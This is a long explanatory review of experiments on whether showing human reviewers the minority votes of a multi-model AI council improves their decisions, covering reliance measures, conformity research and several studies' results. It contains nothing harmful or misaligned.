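# Showing Human Reviewers the Dissenting Votes of an AI Council, and What It Does to Their Decisions

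## What reviewers are shown, and how an effect on their decisions is measured

An AI council is a set of AI models that each vote on the same item, such as a reported post, a factual claim or another model's answer. The majority answer is the council's verdict, and a vote that differs from it is a dissent. A human reviewer often makes the final decision after the models have voted. People disagree about whether seeing the dissent improves that decision. Some favor showing it, hoping that a minority vote will stop the reviewer from following a wrong majority. Others would hide it on most items, because doubt about a correct verdict also causes mistakes. A compromise is to withhold it until the reviewer has formed a view or asks for it.

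Suppose five models read a post that a user reported for harassment. Four vote that it breaks the platform's rule and one votes that it does not. The verdict is to remove the post, and a moderator must decide whether to do so. The platform could show her any of the following.

| Display | What the moderator sees |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The post, with no sign that any model has voted on it |
| Verdict alone | "Breaks the rule" |
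| Tally | "Breaks the rule, 4 to 1" |
| Each model's vote | The five models by name, with the vote of each |
| Votes with reasons | The same list, with a short argument from each model, for instance the dissenter's claim that the insult is a quotation |

If the moderator sees only the verdict, she cannot tell a unanimous council from one that split 3 to 2. The tally shows her the split, but not whether a lone dissenter is a model she has found to be good at spotting irony. If she also sees the models' reasons, she can check them against the post and may learn what the disagreement is about. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) examined models that applied the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky and cited the rules behind their decisions. Two models cited much the same rules when they agreed on a post, but their citations diverged when they disagreed. For one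 pair, the correlation between the rules they cited was 0.87 when they agreed and 0.48 when they disagreed. A moderator who sees only a 4 to 1 tally may therefore miss a dispute over which rule applies.

Timing also matters. The moderator could see the votes with the post, before she has formed an opinion, or only after she has recorded a first answer. The votes could also be hidden until she clicks a button, which she may never do.

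A platform can also use split votes to decide which posts people review, without showing anyone the votes. It might remove a post automatically at 5 to 0 but send it to a moderator at 4 to 1. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a moderation system that refers some posts to people, although its votes come from past cases rather than models. Each sufficiently similar precedent counts as one vote for its own label, and a post goes to human review if the labels remain tied or if no precedent is similar enough. A platform with such a rule must still decide what to show the moderator. Even if it hides the votes, a moderator who knows that only split posts reach her queue will know there was dissent before she reads the post.

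### Where councils come from

The name "council" comes from research on evaluating language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. For *Language Model Council*, published in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference in April 2025, Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2024) had 20 such models write a test of emotional intelligence, answer it, and then judge one another's answers. They wanted to rank the models, and a majority vote was one of three ways they combined the judgments. The paper treats dissent as a trait of the judge. Models that often voted against the majority, which the paper calls contrarian, tended to produce rankings that separated the competitors less clearly. People had a limited part in the study. The researchers had 102 online participants compare pairs of answers themselves, to test the council's ranking against human preferences.

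The idea reached a wider public in November 2025, when Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, released a small program called LLM Council. According to VentureBeat, he wrote it because he wanted to read a book alongside several models, and he said he would not support it. In his description, quoted in Language Log's *LLM Council*, the program sends a question to several models, asks them to review and rank each other's work, and has a "Chairman LLM" produce the final response. According to Harsh Mishra's *LLM Council* (2025), the user receives the chairman's answer and can also open each model's own answer and the rankings the models gave one another. This is close to the last row of the table, except that the user has to open the extra material, and the models rank free-form answers, so there is no yes-or-no tally.

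Neither project was a tool for moderators. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes something closer, a panel of three models that vote on content. The paper compared the panel's majority vote with a single review by a trained professional, using F1, a score lowered by both missed violations and false alarms. The panel came within 1.8 points of the professional in one policy area and within 0.6 in another. But the panel labels content so that a platform can estimate how common violations are, and no reviewer receives its votes as advice.

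Some councils also hold discussions before the final vote. *TurQUaz at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) describes a system for detecting scientific discourse on the web in which each model gives an assessment and a vote. If the votes reach a set level of consensus, the majority decides at once. Otherwise a chairperson model leads rounds of discussion, the members update their positions, and the majority in the last round decides. A 4 to 1 split could become 5 to 0 during the discussion, so anyone who wants to show reviewers the dissent has to choose which round's votes to display.

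### The errors a reviewer can make

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. The moderator over-relies if she removes a harmless post because the council said to, and under-relies if she rejects the council's correct verdict and leaves up a post that breaks the rule. The review also warns against judging reliance by results alone, because a person who merely complies with everything an accurate system advises will still score well.

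Papers use different labels, which makes their figures hard to compare. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) lists several published schemes side by side. When a person starts with a wrong answer, receives correct advice and adopts it, the label is "appropriate reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another.

Anchoring is one of two mechanisms that could lead the moderator to over-rely on the council. The first answer a person sees pulls their later judgment toward it. If "breaks the rule, 4 to 1" appears above the post, she may read the post looking for the violation. If she records her own answer before seeing the votes, that answer may become the anchor instead and make her slow to accept a correct verdict.

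Conformity is movement towards a group's answer, and psychologists divide it into two kinds. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), a study of people advised by panels of AI systems, describes informational conformity as following others in the belief that they are more likely to be right, and normative conformity as going along with a group to gain acceptance or avoid social costs. A moderator who follows four models because she thinks they are unlikely to be wrong together shows informational conformity. If she follows them because she would rather not be the one who overruled them, the conformity is normative. The difference matters for design because better information about how often the models err together might correct informational conformity but would do little about normative conformity.

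The two are hard to separate in data. Tsuchiya and Baba asked participants how much pressure they felt from the AI and how intelligent they thought it was, and correlated each rating with how often participants changed their answers to match the AI. Only three of the 18 correlations in the first of their two studies were statistically significant, so the questionnaire gives at best a rough indication of motive.

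### First answer, advice, final answer

Most of the measures in this field are based on an experimental procedure called the judge-advisor system. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces it to research on how people take advice from each other, and dates the surge in studies with an AI advisor to around 2020. In the full procedure, the "judge" (the person who decides, here the moderator) reads the post and records a first answer, then sees the council's output and records a final answer.

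Researchers need the moderator's first answer because, as Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) explain in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, they otherwise cannot tell whether the council persuaded her or she would have made the same decision anyway. If they know only that she removed the post and that the council's answer was "remove", either could be true, and a count of matching answers mixes the two cases. The switch fraction avoids this. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it as the number of decisions in which the person switched to agree with the system, divided by the number in which the two differed at first. When council members disagree, Tsuchiya and Baba count agreement with the majority.

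A high switch fraction is good or bad depending on who was right. Schemmer and colleagues therefore split it into two rates:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers changed to match a correct verdict ÷ all wrong first answers that met a correct verdict
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct first answers kept against a wrong verdict ÷ all correct first answers that met a wrong verdict

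Suppose the moderator and the council initially disagree on 50 posts, and the council's verdict is right on 35 of them. She switches to the verdict on 16 of those 35, so her RAIR is 16/35, or about 0.46. On the 15 posts where the verdict is wrong, she switches on 4 and keeps her own decision on 11, so her RSR is 11/15, or about 0.73. Her overall switch fraction is 20/50, or 0.40. If she switched at random, she would switch at about the same rate whether the verdict was right or wrong, and her RAIR and RSR would add up to about 1. Hers add up to 1.19, so she has some ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

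The same check helps interpret the experiment in which Schemmer and colleagues introduced the rates. They asked 200 online participants to say whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was wrong on half of the items. Without explanations, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%, so participants switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they switched to correct advice. Schemmer and colleagues take the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but participants mostly kept their initial answers whether the advice was right or wrong. When the AI highlighted the words behind its prediction, RAIR rose to 38.9%, a difference at the edge of significance, while RSR stayed at about 69%. That looks more like participants telling correct advice from wrong advice, though we could not see this from either rate alone.

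RAIR and RSR can miss a benefit of showing dissent. Schemmer and colleagues leave out every case in which the person's first answer matches the advice, since nobody can then tell whom the person relied on. If the moderator first answers "remove" and four models wrongly agree with her, seeing the fifth model's dissent might make her read the post again and leave it up. This is perhaps the most valuable thing a dissent could do, but it would affect only her final accuracy over all posts, not RAIR or RSR.

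All of these measures also need a correct answer, and moderation cases do not always have one. In the Bluesky study, two of the researchers independently judged which model had made the better decision on posts where the models disagreed, which are the posts where there is a dissent to show. Their agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.27 (0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement). Experts can settle the labels before an experiment, but an "error" on such a post may still be a defensible reading of the rule.

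### Why the same items must appear with dissent shown and hidden

The display effect is the difference in decisions, on the same items, between reviewers who see the dissent and reviewers who do not. Comparing posts on which the council split with posts on which it was unanimous, with every vote visible, does not isolate this effect, because the posts themselves differ. If moderators follow the verdict less often on the split posts, that difference may be the reason, rather than the dissent making them more careful.

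But split posts differ from unanimous ones before anyone sees a vote. They are likely to be harder, for people as well as for models, and the verdict on them may be wrong more often. Tsuchiya and Baba, whose panels consisted of small statistical models, compared unanimous with split items in this way, and their data show some sign of this problem. In a task of guessing a stranger's income, participants rated their confidence before seeing any advice. On a scale from 0 to 6, they gave 3.90 for items on which the three advisors agreed and 3.47 for items on which the advisors split. A dating task had a gap in the same direction (3.86 against 3.58), while a task of predicting reoffending had none. So participants may have relied differently on unanimous and split advice partly because the items themselves were different.

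The solution is to take one pool of items and randomly assign reviewers to see the votes or not. The two groups must be different people, because a moderator who has seen the dissent on a post can't then judge it as if they hadn't. If reviewers have to press a button to see the votes, the fair comparison is between those who have the button and those who don't. Reviewers who press it may already be in doubt, so comparing them with those who don't press it would reintroduce the original problem.

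Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, ran an experiment on this pattern. They asked 240 online participants whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from one AI model. The model had assessed each car three times: from the photographs, from the specifications, and from both together. Everyone saw the combined advice. Half of the participants also saw the two partial assessments, which agreed on some cars and conflicted on others. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right on exactly 75% of them in either case. When it was wrong, participants overrode it at these rates:

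| | Partial assessments hidden | Partial assessments shown | Display effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments agreed | 37.5% | 25.0% | −12.5 points |
| Assessments conflicted | 46.2% | 46.7% | +0.5 points |

The table's "shown" column alone overstates the benefit of showing disagreement. In that column, participants caught 46.7% of the errors when they saw a conflict and 25.0% when they saw agreement, a gap of 21.7 points. Of that gap, 8.7 points were present even with the assessments hidden, and 12.5 arose because visible agreement made participants less careful. Showing the conflict contributed half a point.

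These numbers are fragile because each row is based on only eight cars with wrong advice, and Mishra and colleagues call the evidence for the difference in the hidden condition weak. The setting also differs from a council, since a single model produced all the assessments. Participants gave no first answer, so RAIR and RSR can't be calculated. Holding accuracy equal let the researchers show that people treated agreement as proof even though it proved nothing. But it also meant that conflict didn't signal errors, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to dissent that did.

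Even a clean display effect needs separate figures for right and wrong verdicts, because a display that merely makes reviewers more sceptical moves both. When the decision is between two options,

accuracy = p × (share of right verdicts followed) + (1 − p) × (share of wrong verdicts overridden),

where p is the share of verdicts that are right. With p at 75%, as in the car experiment, each percentage point by which reviewers follow right verdicts less often has to bring at least three more points of wrong verdicts overridden, or accuracy falls. For a council that is right on 90% of posts the exchange rate is nine to one.

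## The case for showing dissent

People who favor showing dissent worry that a reviewer who sees only one verdict may accept it too readily. *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) compares the decision to a trial, in which the explanation attached to an AI's prediction is a lawyer's argument and the person who decides is the judge. A judge who hears only one lawyer may accept the argument because nobody answered it. The paper cites earlier work by Bansal and colleagues, in which people who received explanations followed the model more often, whether or not it was right. On this view, a platform that gives the moderator a verdict and the reasons for it should also give her the case against it.

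Unanimity is also a concern because five matching votes look like five separate checks of the post, when the models may all have relied on the same evidence. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, warn that people may defer to a "synthetic consensus" because they wrongly assume that each model reached its answer independently. Tsuchiya and Baba add that anyone can copy an AI many times, so an artificial majority is much easier to produce than a false consensus among human advisors. A single visible dissent gives the moderator a reason to read the post again. Tsuchiya and Baba therefore recommend that panels show minority views as well as the consensus, and suggest highlighting them as prompts for reflection.

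### Asch's experiments and the single ally

The human precedent is a series of conformity experiments that the psychologist Solomon Asch ran in the 1950s. A volunteer sat in a group and said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The other members were secretly working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The right answer was obvious, yet volunteers went along with the group in 37% of these rounds on average, according to Tsuchiya and Baba. Even volunteers who never gave in often explained, without being asked, why they disagreed.

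Asch also varied the size of the majority. Volunteers made errors 2.8% of the time against one opponent and 12.8% against two, and the effect reached full strength at three (*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, 2026). When one member of the group gave the correct answer and the rest gave the wrong one, volunteers made about a quarter as many errors as they did against a unanimous majority. In *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, Lee and Lee (2026) count this weakening by a single ally among the classic findings on majority influence.

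The ally in Asch's experiment said what the volunteer could already see. A dissenting model does the same for the moderator only if her own reading differs from the verdict. Suppose four models vote that an insult in a post breaks the rule, and the fifth votes that it doesn't. If the moderator thinks the insult is a quotation, the fifth model is her ally, and she may find it easier to keep her answer. If she agrees with the four, the fifth is a lone opponent, and Asch's volunteers almost never followed a lone opponent. The experiment therefore supports showing dissent to protect a reviewer who is already right. It offers less support for the hope that dissent will make a mistaken reviewer think again, but it doesn't rule this out, because Asch's lone opponent was obviously wrong, while a lone model may be right about a difficult post.

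Asch's volunteers also had to contradict other people to their faces, which the moderator doesn't have to do. Tsuchiya and Baba review earlier experiments in which people conformed less to robots and virtual characters than to humans on simple perceptual tasks. On uncertain tasks, such as judging what emotion a person feels, people were more willing to treat the robots' answers as information. Moderation is closer to the second kind of task. Groups of AI agents can also create some social pressure. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, a 2024 study of discussions with AI agents, participants' opinions moved further towards the agents' when they talked with several agents rather than one. They also reported more pressure to conform, especially when the agents disagreed with them. But the study measured changes of opinion, so it doesn't show how often people gave up a correct answer.

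### What happens when a second model argues the opposite

Reingold and colleagues ran an early test of showing dissent, using the same items with the dissent shown and hidden. They asked 178 online participants to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. The main model was a simple text classifier that is right on 87% of such reviews. The second was a small neural network, trained on the same data, that is right on 79%. The researchers picked 12 reviews that only the main model got right and 8 that only the second model got right, so the two models disagreed on all 20.

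The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four conditions, with about 45 people in each:

- The main model's prediction alone.
- The prediction with an explanation, in which the words that supported it were highlighted in the review.
- The same prediction and explanation, followed by a statement that another model predicted the opposite, with that model's supporting words highlighted.
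- The main model's prediction with the words for and against it highlighted, all from the main model.

Participants who saw the second model's opposing explanation agreed with the main model's wrong predictions less often than those who saw only the main model's explanation (p < 0.001). Accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions. Over-reliance was higher in the fourth condition, where one model gave a two-sided explanation, than in the condition with a dissenting model (p = 0.009). A second source that reached the opposite conclusion therefore seems to have had an effect beyond that of more text or opposing evidence from the same source. The experiment can't separate the effect of the second model's prediction from that of its explanation, because no group saw that prediction without the highlighted words.

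The fall in over-reliance is good evidence that displaying dissent affects decisions, but the flat accuracy is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose a participant who sees the dissent overrides two more of the main model's 8 wrong predictions. If her total score stays the same, she must also have rejected two more of the 12 correct ones. Her over-reliance falls by 25 percentage points and her under-reliance rises by about 17. Reingold and colleagues argue that accuracy would have dropped if the dissent had only increased under-reliance. This is true, but accuracy also stays flat when participants avoid some errors of one kind and make as many new errors of the other. With about 45 people per condition, the experiment might also have missed a small change in accuracy.

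Results from another group of 45 people, who judged the reviews without any AI, support the less favorable reading. They were right 61% of the time, and none of the four conditions differed significantly from that. This group's answers matched the main model's only slightly more often than expected by chance (kappa 0.115). Kappa rose to 0.34 among participants who saw the main model's prediction and explanation. When participants also saw the dissent, they agreed with the model about as much as people who had no AI, and their answers differed significantly from that group's on only one of the 20 reviews. The dissent appears to have cancelled the influence of the main model's advice, whether good or bad.

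That did not reduce accuracy here because the main model was right on only 60% of the chosen reviews, about as often as people were on their own. If the same participant responded the same way to a main model that was right on 75% of items, she would catch 25 percentage points more of its errors but reject about 17 points more of its correct predictions, and her accuracy would fall by about 6 points. The effect of showing dissent therefore depends heavily on whether a council's split verdicts are closer to 60% or to 90% accurate.

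Participants also saw a dissent on every review, so it couldn't help them tell risky predictions from safe ones. They may have concluded that the main model was unreliable, and they reported less trust in the AI than the other groups did. One participant wrote that they would "consult the AI briefly" and then rely on their own judgment. On most councils, a reviewer would see many unanimous verdicts between the split ones, so a dissent could serve as a warning about a particular item.

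The results only partly support the idea that a lone explanation works as advocacy. Reingold and colleagues expected people to agree more with wrong predictions when they came with an explanation than when they were shown alone, but they don't report finding such an increase. The prediction may have persuaded people on its own. If so, hiding the reasons for the verdict would not remove the problem that the dissent is supposed to solve.

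### How people respond to split panels

Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment more closely resembles the council in the moderator's case, because participants received advice from several AIs that sometimes disagreed. The 348 participants came from a Japanese crowdsourcing platform. Each worked on one of three tasks: predicting whether a person in the United States earned more than $50,000 a year in about 1994, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. Each task had 50 items. Participants answered before and after seeing the advice, and rated their confidence each time.

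The advisors were decision trees, simple models that reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions about the data. The researchers selected 30 to 36 trees per task, each right on 35 of the 50 items, and drew each participant's panel from them at random. For every prediction, they identified the three features that contributed most, and the language model GPT-4o used these to write a short explanation. Participants saw the advisors one after another and had to pick out the features stressed in each advisor's explanation, which made the dissent hard to miss. A moderator with a long queue might not read five explanations so carefully.

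In the first of two studies, the researchers randomly assigned 260 participants to a panel of one, three or five AIs. Participants gave more accurate final answers with three AIs than with one on the income task (73.7% against 70.6%) and the dating task (medians of 68% against 64%). Panel size made no significant difference on the reoffending task, and five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task. Larger panels also did not make people switch more often. Only one of 15 comparisons of reliance across panel sizes was significant. That comparison was of how often final answers matched the majority, which includes cases where people agreed with the majority from the start. In Asch's experiments, by contrast, conformity rose steeply as the number of opponents increased from one to three.

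The differences between unanimous and split advice were much larger. In the tables below, a higher RAIR means people accepted more correct advice, and a higher RSR means they resisted more wrong advice. The last column shows their confidence before and after the advice, on a scale from 0 to 6.

| Three AIs | Vote | Switch fraction | RAIR | RSR | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3–0 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 3.90 → 4.41 |
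| Income | 2–1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 3.47 → 3.26 |
| Reoffending | 3–0 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 3.66 → 4.06 |
| Reoffending | 2–1 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 3.69 → 3.46 |
| Dating | 3–0 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 3.86 → 4.26 |
| Dating | 2–1 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 3.58 → 3.36 |

| Five AIs | Vote | Switch fraction | RAIR | RSR | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 5–0 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 4.16 → 4.59 |
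| Income | 4–1 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 3.65 → 3.87 |
| Income | 3–2 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 3.79 → 3.17 |
| Reoffending | 5–0 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 3.57 → 3.91 |
| Reoffending | 4–1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 3.61 → 3.62 |
| Reoffending | 3–2 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.84 | 3.54 → 3.13 |
| Dating | 5–0 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 3.81 → 4.30 |
| Dating | 4–1 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 3.50 → 3.65 |
| Dating | 3–2 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 3.35 → 3.21 |

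The results for three AIs fit the case for showing dissent well. When a unanimous panel was wrong about someone's income, participants who had started with the right answer gave it up 79% of the time, compared with 40% when the wrong majority was 2 to 1. RSR was significantly higher for split panels on all three tasks. But participants also rejected good advice more often when the panel was split. On the income task, those who had started with a wrong answer kept it 10% of the time against a unanimous correct panel and 54% of the time against a correct majority of 2 to 1.

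The evidence is weaker for a lone dissenter among five, which is the moderator's situation. Participants switched less often at 4 to 1 than at 5 to 0 on the reoffending and dating tasks, but the difference on the income task was not significant. More importantly, RSR did not differ significantly between 5 to 0 and 4 to 1 on any task. On the reoffending task, RSR was slightly lower at 4 to 1, and the clearest change with a single dissent was that people accepted good advice less often, with RAIR falling from 0.68 to 0.35.

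The RSR figures are also imprecise. Unanimous panels were usually right, so few participants can have seen many cases where the panel was unanimously wrong and their own answer was right. The standard deviations for RSR at 5 to 0 and 4 to 1 are mostly close to 0.5, about the maximum for a proportion, which suggests that many participants contributed only one or two such cases. The study could therefore have missed a real benefit of a 4 to 1 split.

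People did not clearly get better at telling good advice from bad when a panel member dissented. RAIR and RSR add up to about 1 when people switch at random. The 15 sums from the tables range from 0.85 to 1.31, with no consistent improvement on split items. When the vote goes from 5–0 to 4–1, the sum rises from 1.19 to 1.31 on the income task, falls from 1.26 to 0.85 on the reoffending task, and hardly changes on the dating task. These are averages across participants, so small differences mean little, but they suggest that people mostly followed split panels less, without getting much better at choosing when to follow them.

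Showing dissent could be useful even if a reviewer can't tell which of the split verdicts are wrong. If a 2 to 1 verdict is less likely to be right than a unanimous one, a reviewer who trusts it less will make better decisions.

Confidence followed a similar pattern. It rose after unanimous advice on every task and fell after 2 to 1 advice. With five-AI panels, average confidence fell significantly only after 3 to 2 advice, on the income and reoffending tasks. After 4 to 1 advice, it rose slightly on all three tasks, though not significantly. These five-AI results don't support Tsuchiya and Baba's conclusion that even one dissenting opinion can make people more cautious. Perhaps people reacted to the share of advisors who disagreed rather than to the presence of a dissenter.

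Final answers were more accurate than first answers on all three tasks when the vote split 4 to 1, but on none of them when it split 3 to 2. The improvement at 4 to 1 must have come from people who switched to follow the majority, because keeping a first answer can't make it more accurate. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest instead that partial disagreement improved accuracy by encouraging people to rely on themselves, and that a near-even split confused them. Self-reliance could have prevented some harmful switches, but comparing first and final answers doesn't show how many the dissent prevented.

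The confusion at 3 to 2 may also have a simpler explanation. A majority that wins by one vote may be right only slightly more often than the participant, and following it would then help her little, however clearly she thought. Some participants did say that disagreement confused them, so both explanations may be partly true.

### Why these results are not a display effect

Tsuchiya and Baba randomised panel size but not whether the panel split, and everyone with a panel of three or five saw all the votes. Participants might therefore have switched less often on the split items even if they had seen only the majority's answer.

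The randomised comparison between one AI and three gives no sign that showing more votes reduces reliance overall. On the income task, people with one AI switched to its answer in 54% of disagreements, and people with three switched to the majority answer in 64%. The figures were 33% and 40% for reoffending, and 43% and 45% for dating. None of these differences was significant. People who see several votes see agreement as well as dissent, and any caution that the dissent produces may be offset by greater trust in unanimous verdicts. The car experiment by Mishra and colleagues is consistent with this explanation, because visible agreement made people catch fewer errors. However, the randomised comparison did not test the effect of hiding dissent, because one tree's prediction is not the same as the majority verdict of three.

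The second study gives some idea of why people followed the panels. Tsuchiya and Baba gave each of the three AIs a photograph of a face, a name and a conversational tone, and tested them with 88 new participants. If people followed the majority mainly to avoid the discomfort of opposing a group, human-like advisors should have had more influence. But accuracy and reliance did not differ significantly from those with the plain panels in the first study. Participants reported a greater sense of making their own decisions on the income task, and found the human-like AIs more helpful in reducing effort on the dating task. Some participants felt pressured, and one called an advisor named William "a bit pushy".

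Participants in the first study also reported little pressure. Their average ratings were between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, whatever the size of the panel. Several said they had treated the votes as evidence, and one described thinking in terms of majority voting. People may not notice or admit to social pressure, but these results suggest that participants followed unanimous AIs mostly because they thought the AIs were probably right. A dissent would then work mainly by weakening that evidence, and less by giving people the courage to disagree, which the ally may have given Asch's volunteers.

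### Experiments that control who disagrees

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomised whether reviewers see a council's minority votes on the same items. In the closest recent work with language models, Lee and Lee assigned the agents' positions instead. They had 127 participants in the United Kingdom and the United States discuss two topics, one of fact and one of values, with three agents based on GPT-4o. Participants rated their opinion from −50 to +50, and also their confidence, before the discussion and after each of four rounds.

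The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three patterns. In the first, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In the second, one agent opposed the participant and two agreed with them. The third began like the second, but one supporter changed sides in the third round and the other in the fourth, so all three agents opposed the participant by the end.

On factual topics, opinions moved fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed the participant, and least when only one did. Lee and Lee interpret this as a sign that minority dissent slows people down and encourages them to deliberate. But participants with one opponent also had two supporters, and may have kept their opinion simply because most of the agents shared it. The study had no group in which all three agents agreed with the participant, so it can't show whether the dissenter had any effect.

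The second pattern is still useful because it represents the case that RAIR and RSR leave out, in which the moderator's first answer agrees with the majority and one model objects. The small opinion changes in this group suggest that the objection often won't make her reconsider, though it sometimes seems to. Some participants dismissed the two supportive agents as "yes-men", saw the dissenter as more independent, and changed their minds when it gave reasons they could check.

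In their full account of the experiment, Lee and Lee connect such cases to a theory by the social psychologist Serge Moscovici. He argued that people often go along with a majority without really changing their minds, whereas a consistent minority makes them examine the question and can change their minds later and more lastingly. Lee and Lee found signs of late reconsideration in only some participants. Their results don't show whether those participants ended up closer to the truth, because the experimental condition determined which side each agent took, and a dissent was no more likely to be right than the majority.

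The third pattern matters for councils that discuss an item before they vote. Participants who watched the agents change sides one by one gained more confidence than those who faced a single dissenter throughout (a standardised difference of about 0.77, which is fairly large). Lee and Lee suggest that growing agreement felt like accumulating evidence, even though the information had not changed. If a platform showed the moderator every round of a discussion in which a 4 to 1 split became 5 to 0, she might trust the verdict more than if she had seen only the final vote. Other participants found unexplained changes of side suspicious, so Lee and Lee propose that the display record why each agent changed sides.

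They also warn that a dissenter can mislead. One agent might cite a plausible but false source, and others might repeat it until the claim looks well supported. Showing minority votes protects reviewers from a mistaken majority but also exposes them to misleading dissent.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tests a related idea by comparing the accuracy of people assigned to a consultancy, in which one advocate argues for an answer, with that of people who follow a debate between opposing sides. The debate format is close to the courtroom that Reingold and colleagues had in mind. But a debate has an opponent on every question, even when the answer is clear, whereas a council produces a dissent only when a member votes differently, so the moderator could also learn something from a unanimous vote.

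## The case against showing dissent on every item

A visible dissent improves the moderator's decisions only if it makes her doubt wrong verdicts more than right ones. People who would hide dissent on most items expect her to doubt both about equally. She would then catch some of the council's errors, but she would also overrule it on posts where it was right, and she would spend longer on each decision. Most councils are right more often than wrong, so she would have more chances to overturn a correct verdict than to fix a wrong one, and her accuracy may stay the same or fall.

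Reingold and colleagues found that accuracy stayed flat, which fits this view. But they chose reviews on which their main model did badly, and their participants saw a dissent every time. A fairer test would use a model that performs about as well as usual and second opinions that sometimes agree with it.

### The same film reviews with and without a second opinion

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) ran such a test in *Does More Advice Help?* In their first experiment, 428 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. The correct answer was based on the star rating that the review's author had given the film. All the workers saw predictions from the same AI model, a classifier that the researchers built from the 2019 language model RoBERTa. The model gave no reasons for its answers and was right on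 15 of the 20 reviews.

The second opinions came from people. Before the experiment, 34 other workers had judged the reviews without any AI, and they were right 64% of the time on average. The researchers picked the three who agreed with the classifier most often, three who agreed with it about half the time, and the three who agreed least. They randomly assigned each participant to see either no second opinion or one from the same trio on every review. These opinions also came without reasons.

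The table compares each group with the participants who saw only the AI's prediction. Cohen's d is the difference between two group means, measured in standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| How often the peers agreed with the AI | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Accuracy | Time per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | Lower (d = 0.26) | Higher (d = 0.14) | No significant change | No significant change |
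| 51% | Lower (d = 0.31) | Higher (d = 0.17) | No significant change | Longer (d = 0.17) |
| 30% | Lower (d = 0.44) | Higher (d = 0.22) | No significant change | Longer (d = 0.15) |

With the peers who usually agreed, over-reliance fell by 12.0 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6.1. Because the AI was right on three-quarters of the reviews, over-reliance had to fall by about 18 points to offset the rise in under-reliance. Accuracy would have dropped by about 1.6 points, which was too small to distinguish from no change in the experiment. If the AI had been right on fewer than about two-thirds of the reviews, the same shifts would have raised accuracy.

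The display caused these differences, but the statistical tests treated all 8,560 decisions as independent even though each participant made 20 of them. One person's decisions tend to resemble each other, so the differences are probably less certain than the tests suggest. The over-reliance figures are also based on only five reviews.

Participants spent about 5 to 8 seconds on each review of 280 to 300 words, which is too short to read it properly. Many must have skimmed the text and relied on the two opinions. Lu and colleagues suggest that participants may have used the amount of disagreement as a rough guide to how good the AI was, without working out which side was right on a given review. A moderator who reads the whole post has a better chance of judging which side is right, though one with a long queue might behave much like these participants.

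### Second opinions that carry an AI label

People might respond differently to a dissent from another model, so the second experiment varied the stated source of the second opinions. It had 516 new participants and used the same 20 reviews and the same classifier. Four groups saw second opinions from either the peers who usually agreed with the AI or those who rarely did. The researchers told two of these groups that the opinions came from another worker, and the other two that they came from another AI model trained with a different algorithm. A fifth group saw no second opinions.

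Under-reliance rose in all four groups that saw second opinions, and over-reliance fell significantly in three of them. Whether the opinions were labeled as human or AI had no significant effect on reliance or accuracy. No group became significantly more accurate than the people who saw only the main AI, and two became less accurate. One saw AI-labeled opinions that usually agreed with the main AI, and the other saw human-labeled opinions that usually disagreed with it.

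The first of those groups was closest to a council, where most models agree most of the time. It was also the only group in which over-reliance did not fall significantly, so its members rejected more correct predictions without clearly catching more errors. But the two groups with lower accuracy differed in both label and level of agreement, and the researchers found no interaction between those factors, so the result doesn't show that dissent from an AI is especially harmful. The opinions labeled as AI were also actually human judgments. A real second model might repeat the main model's mistakes more often than a person would, and so dissent less often when dissent was needed.

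Current councils consist of language models that can explain their answers. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied people working with such models at two trivia tournaments. The 23 experienced players formed nine teams, each playing with two AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On some questions, the team agreed on its own answer, then saw both agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations before giving a final answer.

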